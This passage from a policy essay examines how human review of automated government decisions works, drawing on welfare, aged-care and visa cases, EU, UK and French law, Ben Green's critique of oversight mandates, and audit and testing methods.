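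Reading the tribunal's decision was enough to help Mr D, without any understanding of the visa software. His complaint shows that a reviewer's access to the evidence is of little use if the office assumes that the computer's entry is the evidence, though one complaint cannot show how common such cases are.

In South Africa, the rules for the Social Relief of Distress grant kept evidence from the reviewer. The grant pays R370 a month, about $23, to people with almost no income. Its administrators automatically check income against bank accounts and government databases. As the legal scholar Mark Gaffley explains in Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), one test was whether an applicant had received any bank deposit. The deposit might be a loan, or money the applicant was holding for someone else. A reviewer could find out by asking one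 question and looking at the bank statement.

Applicants for the SRD grant could appeal only online, and they complained that they could not add new evidence. *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports that the High Court in Pretoria found that an appeal repeated the same checks. The same check on the same data gives the same answer, so the appeal reran the software without offering a fresh decision. The organisations that brought the case put the databases' wrongful exclusion rate at 33% and the rejection rate on appeal at 99%. If a third of refusals were wrong, a working appeal system should have reversed far more than 1% of the decisions appealed. However, both figures come from one side of the case, and the people who appeal may differ from those who do not.

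The government estimated that the target group was 18.3 million people, but the number of recipients fell from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million in 2022. A very low income limit also kept numbers down, so the fall does not measure wrongful refusals. About nine million people are now approved, according to Daily Maverick's *SRD grant system design has ‘ulterior purpose’ to exclude people* (2026). Judge Leonard Twala concluded that the government had stayed within its budget by using procedural barriers to keep out people who qualified. The government says the checks are due diligence to avoid paying the wrong people.

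In January 2025 the High Court ruled that the regulations authorising the bank and database checks were unconstitutional. The government appealed to the Supreme Court of Appeal. At the hearing on 25 August 2026 the National Treasury warned that the High Court's order could cost up to R139 billion a year, as Damons reported in *South Africa* (2026). The judges asked whether an online system shuts out people who cannot afford a phone, and reserved judgment.

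### Hours of home care and other results of a formula

A reviewer can check the facts behind a person's home care hours, such as whether the person can wash and eat without help. But nobody can look up how many hours the person needs. Turning the facts into hours takes a judgement, which the people who designed the formula have already made for everyone.

Suppose a woman needs 45 minutes of help with washing and dressing twice a day and half an hour with each of three meals, which comes to three hours a day, or 21 a week. A formula puts her in a group that receives 14 hours a week. A reviewer who checks only the answers on the assessment form will find them correct and confirm the 14 hours. To do more, the reviewer needs either the formula, to recalculate the award, or a professional standard for judging the woman's needs and permission to depart from the formula.

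The second course could be unfair. If other people in the same condition receive 14 hours from a limited budget, giving this woman 21 favours those who happen to get a generous reviewer. An agency can reasonably want a formula to prevent this. The reviewer then has to show how her case differs, which requires some idea of what the formula already counts.

She may also see that 14 hours is too few without knowing whether 19 or 22 would be right. Chiodo and colleagues found that a published catalogue of designs for human involvement neglected this difference. None of its ten patterns let the person abandon the automated task instead of correcting its result. A person must be as capable at the task as the machine to correct the result, but only needs to recognise an error to stop the task. An agency could let its reviewing officials reject a result and pass the case to a specialist.

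Until 2016, nurses at Arkansas's Department of Human Services used their own judgement to set home-care hours for elderly and disabled people on Medicaid, the public health insurance for Americans on low incomes. After that, the nurses filled in a long questionnaire, and an algorithm sorted each person into a group with a fixed allowance. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours a week to 32, as Colin Lecher reported in The Verge in 2018, and the nurse who assessed her could not change the number.

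The litigation that followed showed that the version of the software in use left out problems connected with diabetes, and that a coding mistake gave wrong results for people with cerebral palsy. A nurse with the power to override the software could have restored Dobbs's hours without knowing about either error. But the nurse would have helped only the patients on her own list, and checking the answers on the form would not have revealed the cause. To find the errors and help everyone affected, someone had to examine the algorithm.

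The courts stopped the scheme on a different ground. In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order against it because the department had probably failed to give the public proper notice of the new rule. A trial judge made the order permanent in 2018. Neither ruling settled how many hours anyone should have received.

Australia introduced a similar arrangement nationwide on 1 November 2025. An assessor interviews an older person about their health and circumstances and enters the answers into the Integrated Assessment Tool. The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system* describes the tool as a rules-based algorithm. One algorithm sets the level of funding for care at home, and another sets the person's place in the queue. The assessor cannot change either result, even when she believes on clinical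 grounds that it is wrong.

Assessors had expected to be able to override the tool. A departmental guide of May 2025 told them they could accept or adjust its results, and the software had buttons for doing so, according to HelloCare (2025). Yet *What are human assessors good for*, in The Medical Republic, reports that a Senate inquiry heard the decision to remove the override was made in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget, which the government presented in May 2024. The guide therefore appears to have promised assessors a power that ministers had decided to remove a year earlier.

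Liao, in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway*, counts 989 requests for review since the launch, compared with 170 in the whole of 2024–25. By early June the department had finished 606. It affirmed 92 decisions and varied or set aside 132, while applicants withdrew 215 requests and another 102 had no legal standing. The remaining 65 are unexplained. The department changed 59% of the 224 decisions on which it clearly ruled. People with strong cases are more likely to ask for a review, so the error rate among all assessments may be far lower.

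It is less clear what reviewers could do in those 132 cases. The independent MP Kate Chaney writes in The New Daily's *We said ‘never again’ after Robodebt* that a departmental reviewer or the Administrative Review Tribunal can only order another assessment, after which the system makes the decision again. If so, a review can correct the answers fed into the tool but not the result the tool produces from them. The government has since added an escalation pathway for complex cases, but according to Liao, assessors can change only what goes into the system, and the algorithm still decides the funding.

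An assessor who controls only the answers given to the software still has to predict its output, which a fresh decision was supposed to make unnecessary. If she thinks a woman needs more care, she has to work out which answers would produce it. She must know the formula to do that, and she will be tempted to record answers that are not quite true. She would have neither problem if she could enter a different level of funding herself.

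The Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, published a critical report on the tool on 26 October 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), he found that the department had administered the tool unreasonably and that the law gave assessors no authority to replace its decisions. He did not test whether the results were clinically correct or how often they were wrong. The department pointed to 22,000 live trials of the tool's questions in 2023 and more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25. Anderson replied that the trials had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. This may explain why a Senate hearing was told that nobody had trialled the algorithm before launch.

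SocialMag's *Aide à domicile : en Australie, un algorithme fixe les droits des seniors* describes one complaint from the family of a woman with a progressive neurological disease, who faced a wait of ten to eleven months. The tool had repeatedly failed to account for the urgency of fast-moving illnesses. In June 2026, seven months after the launch, the government created a priority pathway for motor neurone disease. An assessor with the power to override the tool could have moved such a patient up the queue on the day of the visit.

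The department says a standard method shares limited funding consistently and fairly. That is a serious argument for having a formula, but a weaker one for removing every exception to it. However, when a fresh decision needs a repeat visit, that visit takes an assessor away from people waiting for a first assessment. In October 2025 about 113,150 people were already waiting, for 53.5 days on average.

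### Scores about the future

A reviewer cannot check a risk score against a right answer, because the outcome it predicts has not happened yet. RentSense, the British system that predicts which tenants will not pay their rent, may give a tenant a high score in March, but an official reviewing the score that month cannot know whether she will fall behind in June.

Waiting until June to see whether the tenant pays gives little evidence of how well the reviewer judged her case. Suppose that 30 in every 100 tenants with her score go on to miss their rent, and the reviewer clears her. If she pays, the reviewer may have added nothing to the score, because 70 of the 100 would have paid anyway. If she does not pay, the reviewer may still have judged sensibly on what was known in March. Only the results of many such decisions can show whether the reviewer improves on the score, and comparing those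 results is institutional oversight.

The reviewer can check the payment records behind the score, as she would check an income. She may also have information about the tenant that the score leaves out, but to use it she has to know what the score already includes. If she treats the tenant's missed payment in December as an extra reason for concern, she counts it twice, because the score is based on payment patterns. If the tenant lost her job last week, the payment records cannot show it yet, and the reviewer should take it into account. A reviewer who has only the score cannot tell whether it already reflects a given fact. She needs a list of the features the score uses, the date of the data, and the share of people with this score who fell behind.

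An office can avoid some of this by having the reviewer ask whether today's facts justify the step it wants to take, rather than whether the tenant will fall behind. An offer of advice needs little justification, but a threat of eviction needs actual arrears, which the reviewer can verify. She then makes a fresh decision on a question she can answer, and the score is used only to choose which file she opens first.

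An official can review a decision without predicting the software only if the software keeps every lawful option available. Immigration and Customs Enforcement, the American agency that detains migrants, uses a risk tool that recommends what to do with each person. *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* (Talbert, 2026) recounts how the agency removed "release" from the possible recommendations, and cites a study which estimated that the change halved the number of releases. An officer who reads a single recommendation to detain cannot tell that the tool could not have recommended anything else.

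### A file that the software has helped to write

The argument for a fresh decision assumes that the software has not already shaped the evidence the reviewer sees. Talbert doubts this for disability benefits in the United States. Examiners who make the initial decision must use a program called the Electronic Claims Analysis Tool. It leads them through the five steps prescribed by regulation, with set screens and required fields, and then produces a standard explanation of the decision. That explanation goes into the file that judges later read.

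The examiner decides the claim, but the program fixes the order in which the examiner considers the evidence and the options available at each point. Without changing any regulation, the Social Security Administration used a single update to stop examiners from basing a decision on a particular rule in the tables that combine a claimant's age, education, work history and physical capacity. If the program makes a lawful line of reasoning hard to enter, the explanation will not contain it, and a judge will not know that anything is missing.

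That update was meant to stop examiners from using the rule by accident, so it may well have improved decisions. Talbert offers a legal analysis and does not measure how often the tool's design has changed a result. American claimants who appeal far enough also get a fresh decision from an administrative law judge, who holds a new hearing and is not bound by the examiner's explanation. At that hearing, claimants can testify and add medical evidence. The tool therefore matters most to claimants who give up before that stage, and to those whose judge takes the examiner's explanation as a starting point.

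Talbert wants agencies to disclose how such mandatory tools order and limit an official's reasoning, and to consult the public before making changes that substantially affect outcomes. A simpler protection is for the reviewer to get the original medical reports and the claimant's account along with the form.

### What the law asks for

Laws on human review differ in whether they require power over the case, understanding of the software, or both. They also differ in who must understand the software.

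Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if these have legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law, and public bodies mostly rely on the last. Under the first two exceptions, the person can demand human intervention, state her view and contest the decision. Under the third, the law must provide "suitable measures" to protect her, but the article does not list them. European data protection regulators explained in 2018 guidelines that, for human involvement to count, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. This is close to the fresh-decision view, since the guidelines do not require the reviewer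 to know how the software works.

The Court of Justice of the European Union made Article 22 of the GDPR harder to avoid in its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had calculated a score for a woman whom a lender then refused a loan. The agency argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The same reasoning should apply to a benefits office that buys a risk score and has an official sign whatever the score suggests. The test is how much the outcome depends on the score, regardless of what the official knows about statistics.

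*Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, which the same court decided in February 2025, concerned how an automated decision must be explained. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract of €10 a month after an automated credit check. The regulation entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of such decisions, and the court held that the customer could ask for an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used on her data. A complicated formula would not be enough, but telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be. If the company claims trade secrecy, it must show the material to a regulator or court, which weighs the interests on both sides. Someone at the company must therefore understand the system well enough to explain a result after it has been produced, but does not need to be able to predict the next one.

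The European Union's AI Act goes further. Article 14 deals with human oversight of high-risk systems, which include those that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits. Its first three paragraphs require developers to design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively, with the aim of limiting risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The measures must suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the context, and they can be built into the product or left for the operator to carry out. The fourth paragraph lists what the overseer must be in a position to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

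- (a) understand the system's relevant capacities and limits and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- (b) stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output when other evidence speaks against it;
- (c) interpret the output correctly;
- (d) decide not to use the system in a given case, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- (e) interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

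Under the fifth paragraph, two competent people must separately confirm a match by a remote biometric identification system, such as face recognition, before anyone acts on it. Some police and border work is exempt.

Clauses (d) and (e) concern the official's powers, and an official can exercise the one in (d) by deciding the case afresh. Clauses (a) and (c) require knowledge of the system. Clause (a) comes close to requiring prediction, because nobody can notice unexpected performance without an idea of what to expect. A separate article requires the operator to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

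These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them, as the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The new date for benefit systems is 2 December 2027. Even then, the act will not cover much of the software in public offices, because its definition of AI is not meant to include programs that only carry out rules written by people. The formula behind Universal Credit would probably not count as AI under that definition, and Australia's aged-care tool might not either.

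Britain replaced its own version of Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging this must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, and ministers can define the phrase further by regulation. People affected by a significant automated decision can get information about it, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. In earlier guidance on AI, the Information Commissioner's Office said that reviewers should have the authority and competence to go against a recommendation, and should weigh and interpret it using all the available input data and other relevant factors. Reviewers need some grasp of what a recommendation means to interpret it, but the guidance puts the emphasis on the case.

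France has the strictest rule on how well an authority must understand its software. In June 2018 the Constitutional Council, which reviews French legislation, upheld with conditions a law that let the administration make individual decisions by algorithm alone (decision 2018-765 DC). The administration must tell the person that an algorithm made the decision and, on request, explain the algorithm's main features. If explaining how the algorithm works would breach a protected secret, the administration may not base a decision solely on it. When someone challenges the result within the administration, the authority must decide again without relying on the algorithm alone. It must also master the algorithm and any changes to it, so that it can explain in detail to the person how it was applied to her. The administration therefore may not base a decision solely on an algorithm that revises its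 own rules without the administration's control and approval.

| Source | Power over the case | Understanding of the software |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, with the 2018 guidelines | Reviewer can change the decision and considers all relevant data | Not required of the reviewer |
| *SCHUFA* | A person who draws strongly on a score does not take it outside Article 22 | Not addressed |
| *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* | Not addressed | The body behind the decision must be able to explain it |
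| AI Act, Article 14 | Overseer can disregard, override or stop the system | Overseer knows its capacities and limits and can interpret its output |
| UK act of 2025, with the earlier guidance | Meaningful involvement, and intervention on request | Reviewer interprets the recommendation |
| Decision 2018-765 DC | On challenge, authority does not rely on the algorithm alone | Authority must master the algorithm and explain it in detail |

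None of these rules requires a reviewing official to predict what the software will do in a particular case. The French arrangement fits the cases best, because the reviewer makes a fresh decision and the authority is responsible for understanding the system. In Arkansas, a reviewer with the power to override the algorithm could have helped Dobbs, but helping every other patient with the same condition would have required someone who understood it.

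Chiodo and colleagues criticise both Article 22 and Article 14 for treating human involvement as one simple thing. They also see a trade-off that better drafting cannot remove. The more a person takes part in the process, the easier the result is to explain, but the harder it is to say whether the person or the machine was responsible for it. A person with little real influence can end up blamed for a faulty system, a role the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish has called a "moral crumple zone". Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, objects to duties of human review more generally, and his critique is part of the case for moving oversight to the institution.

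In Australia, a law can make a person responsible for a decision she took no part in. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026), which advises agencies on drafting legislation, says that a law authorising automated decisions must nominate a human decision-maker, usually a minister or a senior official. The law then treats each automated decision as hers. This gives a claimant someone to take to court, but the nominee need not have seen the file. The note also separates decisions based on objective criteria from those that involve judgement, such as whether a person has made reasonable efforts, and says agencies should seek advice from the Attorney-General's Department before automating decisions that involve judgement.

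### Australia's reform proposals of 2026

The dispute over aged care led to several proposals to restore human judgement. A bill from the opposition senator Anne Ruston would let qualified assessors change the tool's results, require notices to explain how the tool was used, and allow reassessment for people assessed since November 2025. The Senate passed the bill, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*, but the governing Labor Party then moved to shut down debate on it, Aged Care Insite reported.

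The Ombudsman recommended a similar power for when a result is clinically inappropriate or against the older person's interests, but the department only noted the recommendation. The government instead expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027, and an independent review of the tool is due in the first half of that year. In *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), Kate Chaney MP objects that the government's fix covers only cases that are "clearly incorrect". That test suits a wrong date of birth better than a disputed number of hours, where a good clinician may be fairly sure that the result is wrong but unable to call it clearly wrong. On 29 November 2026, Yesil Science's *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (2026), a brief news item, reported that a Senate committee had also called for immediate legislation to permit overrides.

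Chaney's own bill, which she introduced on 7 September, would apply across the federal government. According to Kate Chaney MP's *Push for path to appeal computer-determined health care* (2026), it would require agencies to tell people about automated decisions, give officials an override in high-risk cases and create a public register under the Ombudsman. The government is unlikely to support it because the Attorney-General is preparing a separate framework. A register would fill a gap, since the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner looked at the websites of 23 agencies with legal authority to automate decisions and found that only four disclosed doing so.

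By contrast, another government bill would allow computers to make "evaluative determinations" under the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which funds support for disabled people. These are decisions that involve discretion, judgement or a state of mind. In these decisions, a reviewer has the least to check the result against, and so depends most on being free to decide for herself. Ed Santow, a former Human Rights Commissioner, warns that people would find it harder to get an automated decision under the scheme reviewed.

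## The case for moving oversight from the official to the institution

The power to override software helps a claimant only if officials use it well. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) argues that they mostly do not, and that laws requiring human review have made it easier for governments to adopt bad systems. He proposes moving the main check from the individual official to the public body, which would have to show that a system is fit for use before using it in anyone's case. A public body can also examine results across many cases, which does not require anyone to predict any one decision.

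### What 41 policies expect of officials

Green collected laws, bills and official guidance from around the world. He added documents on two disputed kinds of American risk score, one for criminal courts and one that helps child-protection staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, choose which cases to investigate. Of the 41 documents, 20 restrict decisions made "solely" by automation, 14 stress the official's discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement.

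A ban on solely automated decisions does not cover the many systems in which an official already makes the final decision, and an office can avoid the ban by adding an official who approves everything. The *SCHUFA* judgment, which came a year after Green's article, made this harder in Europe. Twelve of the laws let people ask for human intervention afterwards, but by then the decision has already harmed them, and they may not know they have the right to ask.

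The policies that stress officials' discretion assume that officials will spot the software's mistakes, but Green cites research in which people followed wrong advice and overruled good advice. None of the seven policies that require "meaningful" human involvement defines the word, but together they call for officials who can disagree with the software, understand it, and weigh all the relevant information. Green replies that officials in most high-stakes settings can already disagree, with little visible benefit. He adds that explanations can increase people's trust in wrong recommendations, and that people still rely too heavily on software after training.

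Much of this research concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again. An official who checks an income against a payslip can see the correct figure, so Green's criticism is weaker for such checks than for risk scores. He also reports an exception in Allegheny County, where staff overrode many of the risk score's errors.

### How a duty of review can protect bad software

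If a minister can answer every doubt about a system by pointing to the official who checks it, people stop asking whether the system should be used. Green's main example is *State v. Loomis* (2016). The Wisconsin Supreme Court let sentencing judges consult COMPAS, the secret score that Rudin matched with a short list of rules, as long as they used their own discretion and received a list of concerns about it. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green sees a contradiction here, because a score that isn't allowed to change any sentence can't improve sentencing. He thinks the court should have decided whether COMPAS was accurate and fair enough to put before a judge.

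The court's distinction between informing a sentence and determining it is less confused than Green suggests, because a factor can change the outcome in close cases without deciding the others. But drawing that distinction did not test the score, and the court defended the score's use in Loomis's case on the ground that it had not changed his sentence.

Review duties also affect who takes the blame. Detroit police arrested a Black man based on a plainly wrong face-recognition match. The three companies behind the system blamed the officers, and the police chief said on television, "What failed was a horrible investigation." The department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. But the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds him and the vendors more responsible than the detective because they chose to use it.

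He concludes from such cases that, as a general rule, an office should repair or stop using software that it trusts only if staff override it often. The rule still allows overrides for rare cases. Australia's aged-care tool might set reasonable funding for most people but still need an exception for a patient whose illness progresses quickly.

### Justify the system, then put it to the public

Green proposes that an agency first write a report with two parts. He does not want the software to run without the official.

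In the first part, the agency explains why the software belongs in the decision at all. Some uses are out of the question, and Green would ban police face recognition outright. For the rest, the agency considers how much individual judgement the decision needs and how far the software deserves trust. To be trustworthy in this sense, the software must have passed rigorous tests on the task at hand, and its code and training data must be open to inspection. The higher the stakes, the stricter the tests. Green combines the two considerations like this:

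| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Software less trustworthy | People decide, with software only where research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| Software more trustworthy | Software decides, mostly or alone | People decide, with software only where research shows a benefit |

A benefit calculation such as Universal Credit's belongs in the left-hand column, and a decision about a person's weekly hours of home care belongs in the right-hand one. For home care hours, the result of even a well-tested formula should not be final.

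In the second part, the agency shows that people can work with the software. Developers first run laboratory experiments with members of the public, which are quick and cheap, to find problems in how people work with it. They then repeat the experiments with the officials who will use it. The agency may adopt the software only if the results suggest that it improves officials' decisions and that officials can supervise it. Afterwards the agency records when officials override the software, partly to see whether they treat racial groups differently. Green assumes that review does not work unless the agency provides evidence that it does.

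The second stage is public approval of the report. For cities, Green points to a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires departments to get the city council's approval for surveillance technology after a public report and an open meeting. State and federal agencies could follow the procedure for new regulations, in which they publish a proposal, take comments and justify the final version in light of those comments. American law sometimes already requires this procedure, as the Arkansas home-care ruling shows.

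None of the policies in Green's survey required an agency to test people and software together before release, or to obtain public approval. The case for his proposal therefore rests on the failures of the existing approach, since the proposal itself has no track record.

### Twelve assumptions and a misleading loop

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the authority that oversees how the European Union's own institutions handle personal data, has reached similar conclusions. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) lists twelve common assumptions that the authority considers mistaken:

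- **About the software:** it will only meet the conditions its designers planned for, and it will hand unusual cases to a person.
- **About people working with software:** automation does not influence their judgement; a decision is not automated if a person supervises it; the official has real authority to decide; people and machines do better together; the official has workable means to override the system; explanations improve oversight; and oversight can make up for a system's defects.
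- **About the officials:** they know what to do, they are able to do it, and they intend to protect the people affected.

Several of these assumptions failed at once in Poland. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used software that sorted unemployed people into three categories that determined how much help they received. Advisers had the authority to change a person's category, but only managers could have changed the conditions that made this difficult. Advisers had too many clients, too little training and no clear guidance on when to overrule the software, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overruling it because they feared scrutiny from above.

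The EDPS illustrates each assumption with a case or study, which shows that the assumption can fail but not how often. It is more confident in reviewing officials than Green is, and recommends giving them more time, better training and protection from reprisals when they overrule the software. But it concludes that officials cannot make up for a system's inherent flaws, and calls for institutional review such as public evaluation and approval before release.

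Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, object to the phrase "human in the loop" itself. They compare its use with greenwashing, in which a company advertises its concern for the environment and omits the damage it does. The phrase comes from the remote control of machines, where a sensor reported what the machine was doing, a controller sent an instruction back, and a person could sit between the two. A decision about a benefit usually has no such loop, because it goes out to the claimant and nothing comes back. The everyday expression adds to the confusion, because someone who is "in the loop" at work receives information but rarely has to act on it.

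Chiodo and colleagues tried to keep the phrase usable by defining degrees of involvement, whereas Wilson and colleagues would rather not use it for decision software. They note that rules limited to solely automated decisions give companies a reason to claim that a person takes part. Anyone who hears this claim should ask whether the person helps train the software or checks its decisions, what effect the person has, and what evidence shows it. Their argument is about language, and they do not count how many agencies make empty claims. An office can also supply the missing feedback by using the errors it finds to correct the software.

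### Checks before and during release

Some of the checks that supply this return path can begin before the software decides anything.

Traceability means a record that links each rule in the code to the legal provision it carries out. A useful entry gives the section of the act, the place in the code, the date of the version, the person who approved the interpretation and a worked example. Staff can check the record for provisions that the programmers left out and for rules in the code that have no basis in the law. In Arkansas, where the software omitted problems connected with diabetes, this check might have exposed the gap before any patient lost care. When parliament amends a section, staff can also see which code to change.

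A partial record helps less. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) is a study of Avola, a program that applies written legal rules to help caseworkers in an unnamed Dutch city decide who qualifies for welfare. The city's public register of algorithms lists the legal articles behind Avola. An internal assessment of the program's effect on fundamental rights mentions "legal tests" before release but does not describe them. These documents would not show an ombudsman how Avola turns an article into a rule.

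When new software runs beside the old, both programs process the same cases, but only the old results take effect. Suppose 10,000 cases go through both and the results differ in 240. Staff read those 240 files and sort the differences into the old program's mistakes, the new program's mistakes and the changes that the legislator wanted. They do not have to guess in advance where the new program will go wrong. The same comparison can be made when software replaces human decisions. If the Arkansas department had compared its nurses' allowances with the algorithm's, it would probably have noticed how much care people with cerebral palsy were losing, though it would still have had to work out which figure was right. The method cannot reveal a mistake that the old and the new program share.

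In a staged release, the office uses the new software for a small random share of claimants, perhaps 1%, then for 10%, then for everyone. Before it starts, it writes down how many errors will halt the release. A fault then harms few people while staff look for it, provided each stage lasts long enough for the fault to appear. A trial that covered only one of Danielle Johnson's normal assessment periods would have found nothing wrong.

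### What a clean audit shows

Once the software is running, auditors can draw cases at random and work out each decision again. If they find no errors, the error rate is probably low, but how low they can conclude it is depends on how many cases they checked.

Suppose the software gets a share *p* of its decisions wrong. The chance that one random case is correct is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* random cases are all correct is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The auditors want the error rate at which a clean result would be a 5% fluke:

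(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. If the true error rate were higher than 3/*n*, more than 95% of such audits would have found at least one error, so statisticians call 3/*n* the 95% upper bound. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication in a sample of more than 30 patients.

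If an audit of 300 randomly selected cases finds no errors, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 1%. In a scheme with a million claimants, almost 10,000 decisions could still be wrong. To lower the bound to 0.1%, auditors need to check about 3,000 cases and find no errors.

Random audits can easily miss rare errors. In a scheme with a million claimants, an error that affects one in 1,000 would give about a thousand people the wrong award. A random audit of 500 cases would have about a 61% chance (0.999^500) of missing all of them.

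Auditors should therefore also deliberately draw cases from rare groups. Suppose the thousand wrong awards all fall within a group of 2,000 people with an unusual payday, so that the software fails half the group. A random audit of 500 will contain, on average, one member of it. If the auditors draw just five files from the group, the chance that all five are correct is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. Those five files are far more likely to reveal the fault than 500 random ones. To estimate the overall error rate, the auditors weight each group's error rate by its share of claimants. This group makes up 0.2% of claimants and half of its awards are wrong, so it adds 0.1 percentage points to the overall rate.

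Someone still has to think of which group to check, which takes some prediction of where the software might fail. The data can suggest candidates, such as people whose awards jump while their job and household stay the same. Johnson's fluctuating awards would have put her in that group. The EDPS advises auditors to check more cases where the risk is high or the software's confidence is low, and to make the sample broad enough to show differences between groups.

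The rule also assumes that auditors recognise every error in the files they check. If they recognise only half, finding no errors in 300 files supports an upper bound of 2% on the error rate instead of 1%.

### Testing the reviewers and the off switch

An office can measure how many errors its reviewers catch by planting errors in the cases they review. Airports do this with Threat Image Projection, in which software adds fictional weapons to X-ray images at unpredictable moments and then tells screeners whether they caught them. The EDPS recommends the technique as a way to keep people alert when real errors are rare.

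A benefits office could slip 50 files with known errors into the reviewers' queue, as long as it withdraws them before anyone receives a letter. If the reviewers catch 30, their detection rate is about 60%, although with so few files the true rate could be roughly 45% to 74%. If they also found 12 real errors that month, they probably missed about eight others. This estimate holds only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones, and it can't account for kinds of error that nobody has thought of.

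An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. That rate alone doesn't show whether the officers were careless or the recommendations were good. The share of planted errors that the officers caught would help to show which.

A stop function needs a person with the authority to use it and a safe state for the system to stop in. If a benefits office switched off its program, nobody would be paid, so the safe state may be to repeat last month's award. For automatic visa cancellations like Mr D's, it is to leave every visa in force. An office also needs staff who can do the work by hand. Green cites the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's warning that automation can erode people's skills, and an office may discover the loss only when it needs those skills. It can find out sooner by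 halting the software in one district once or twice a year, timing how long payments take and counting the mistakes.

An office can use appeals to spot possible problems if it counts them by rule and by type of claimant. Suppose a rule normally leads to four successful appeals a month. Chance alone would produce 12 or more about once in a thousand months, so a month with 12 deserves an investigation. The sharp rise in review requests after Australia introduced its aged-care tool was a good reason to investigate, although it did not show how many results were wrong.

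In the Dutch city, complaints about Avola go to the caseworker responsible for the file. According to the internal assessment, nobody tracks error measures because errors are "so marginal that no number can be attached to it". De Troya and colleagues infer that the city may never combine its complaints, so a fault that affects many people could look like a series of separate mishaps. They describe this as a possible scenario and did not find an actual fault of this kind.

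A low number of successful appeals is harder to interpret, because the decisions may be right or the appeals may just repeat the original checks, as with South Africa's relief grant. Appeals can reveal wrong decisions only if someone reviews each case afresh.

### When the institution misses the error

Institutions overlook errors too. The designers of Universal Credit appear to have overlooked the payday problem, and quality checks in Australia missed an unlawful practice, as the discussion of changed circumstances describes. Political approval does not guarantee that errors will be caught either. In the Dutch city, the aldermen already approve or reject systems before use, which resembles Green's second stage, but they rely on the results of risk assessments, and Avola's fundamental rights assessment contained no error rate. Voters may also be content with a harsh system if it affects people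 they dislike.

The EDPS discusses a proposal by the legal scholar Johann Laux to plan for failure by building distrust into institutions. Auditors would serve limited terms, several people would share each decision, offices would publish their tests of human oversight, and the people affected could go to court. The EDPS warns that even these measures may not work in an organisation whose own norms are biased.

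Using several checks also helps because each misses different errors. Running programs side by side misses old errors, random audits miss rare ones, and appeals miss those affecting people who do not complain, so an error goes undetected only if every check misses it. The protection is weaker when every check relies on the same reading of the law. An audit, a side-by-side comparison and a case review would all have measured Johnson's award against the same regulation, and it took a court to find that the department had acted irrationally in making no exception to that regulation.

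Public registers exist because outsiders can challenge an office only if they know what systems it runs. The Dutch city's register describes 18 systems in use and names Avola's complaints procedure, but for each impact assessment it gives only the word "Yes". Staff from civil society groups and the municipal ombudsman told de Troya and colleagues that this was far too little. The study had eight participants and looked at a single tool, but Rotterdam's auditors had similar doubts about their city's register and could not tell whom it was meant to inform. Earlier research cited in the study found that compiling the entries pushes government staff to take stock of their systems and risks. The register that Kate Chaney has proposed for Australia might therefore improve agencies' record-keeping before it helps many claimants.

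### Vendors who report on themselves

An agency that buys its software can justify it only as well as the vendor's information allows. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examines how much vendors reveal. More than 600 American public bodies belong to the GovAI Coalition, which asks vendors to complete a FactSheet of 23 open-ended questions about how their product works. Two researchers scored all 39 FactSheets that the coalition had received by October 2025, and the team interviewed 19 vendors and public officials.

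Vendors described the purpose of their products fairly well. But 21 of the 39 FactSheets contained no performance results, and 18 of those named a measure without giving a number. Little or no information about training data appeared in 22. One vendor claimed "90% response accuracy based on internal testing", without describing the cases tested. Another answered the performance question by citing the time its customers saved on writing reports. No vendor reported a test on public data that a buyer could repeat.

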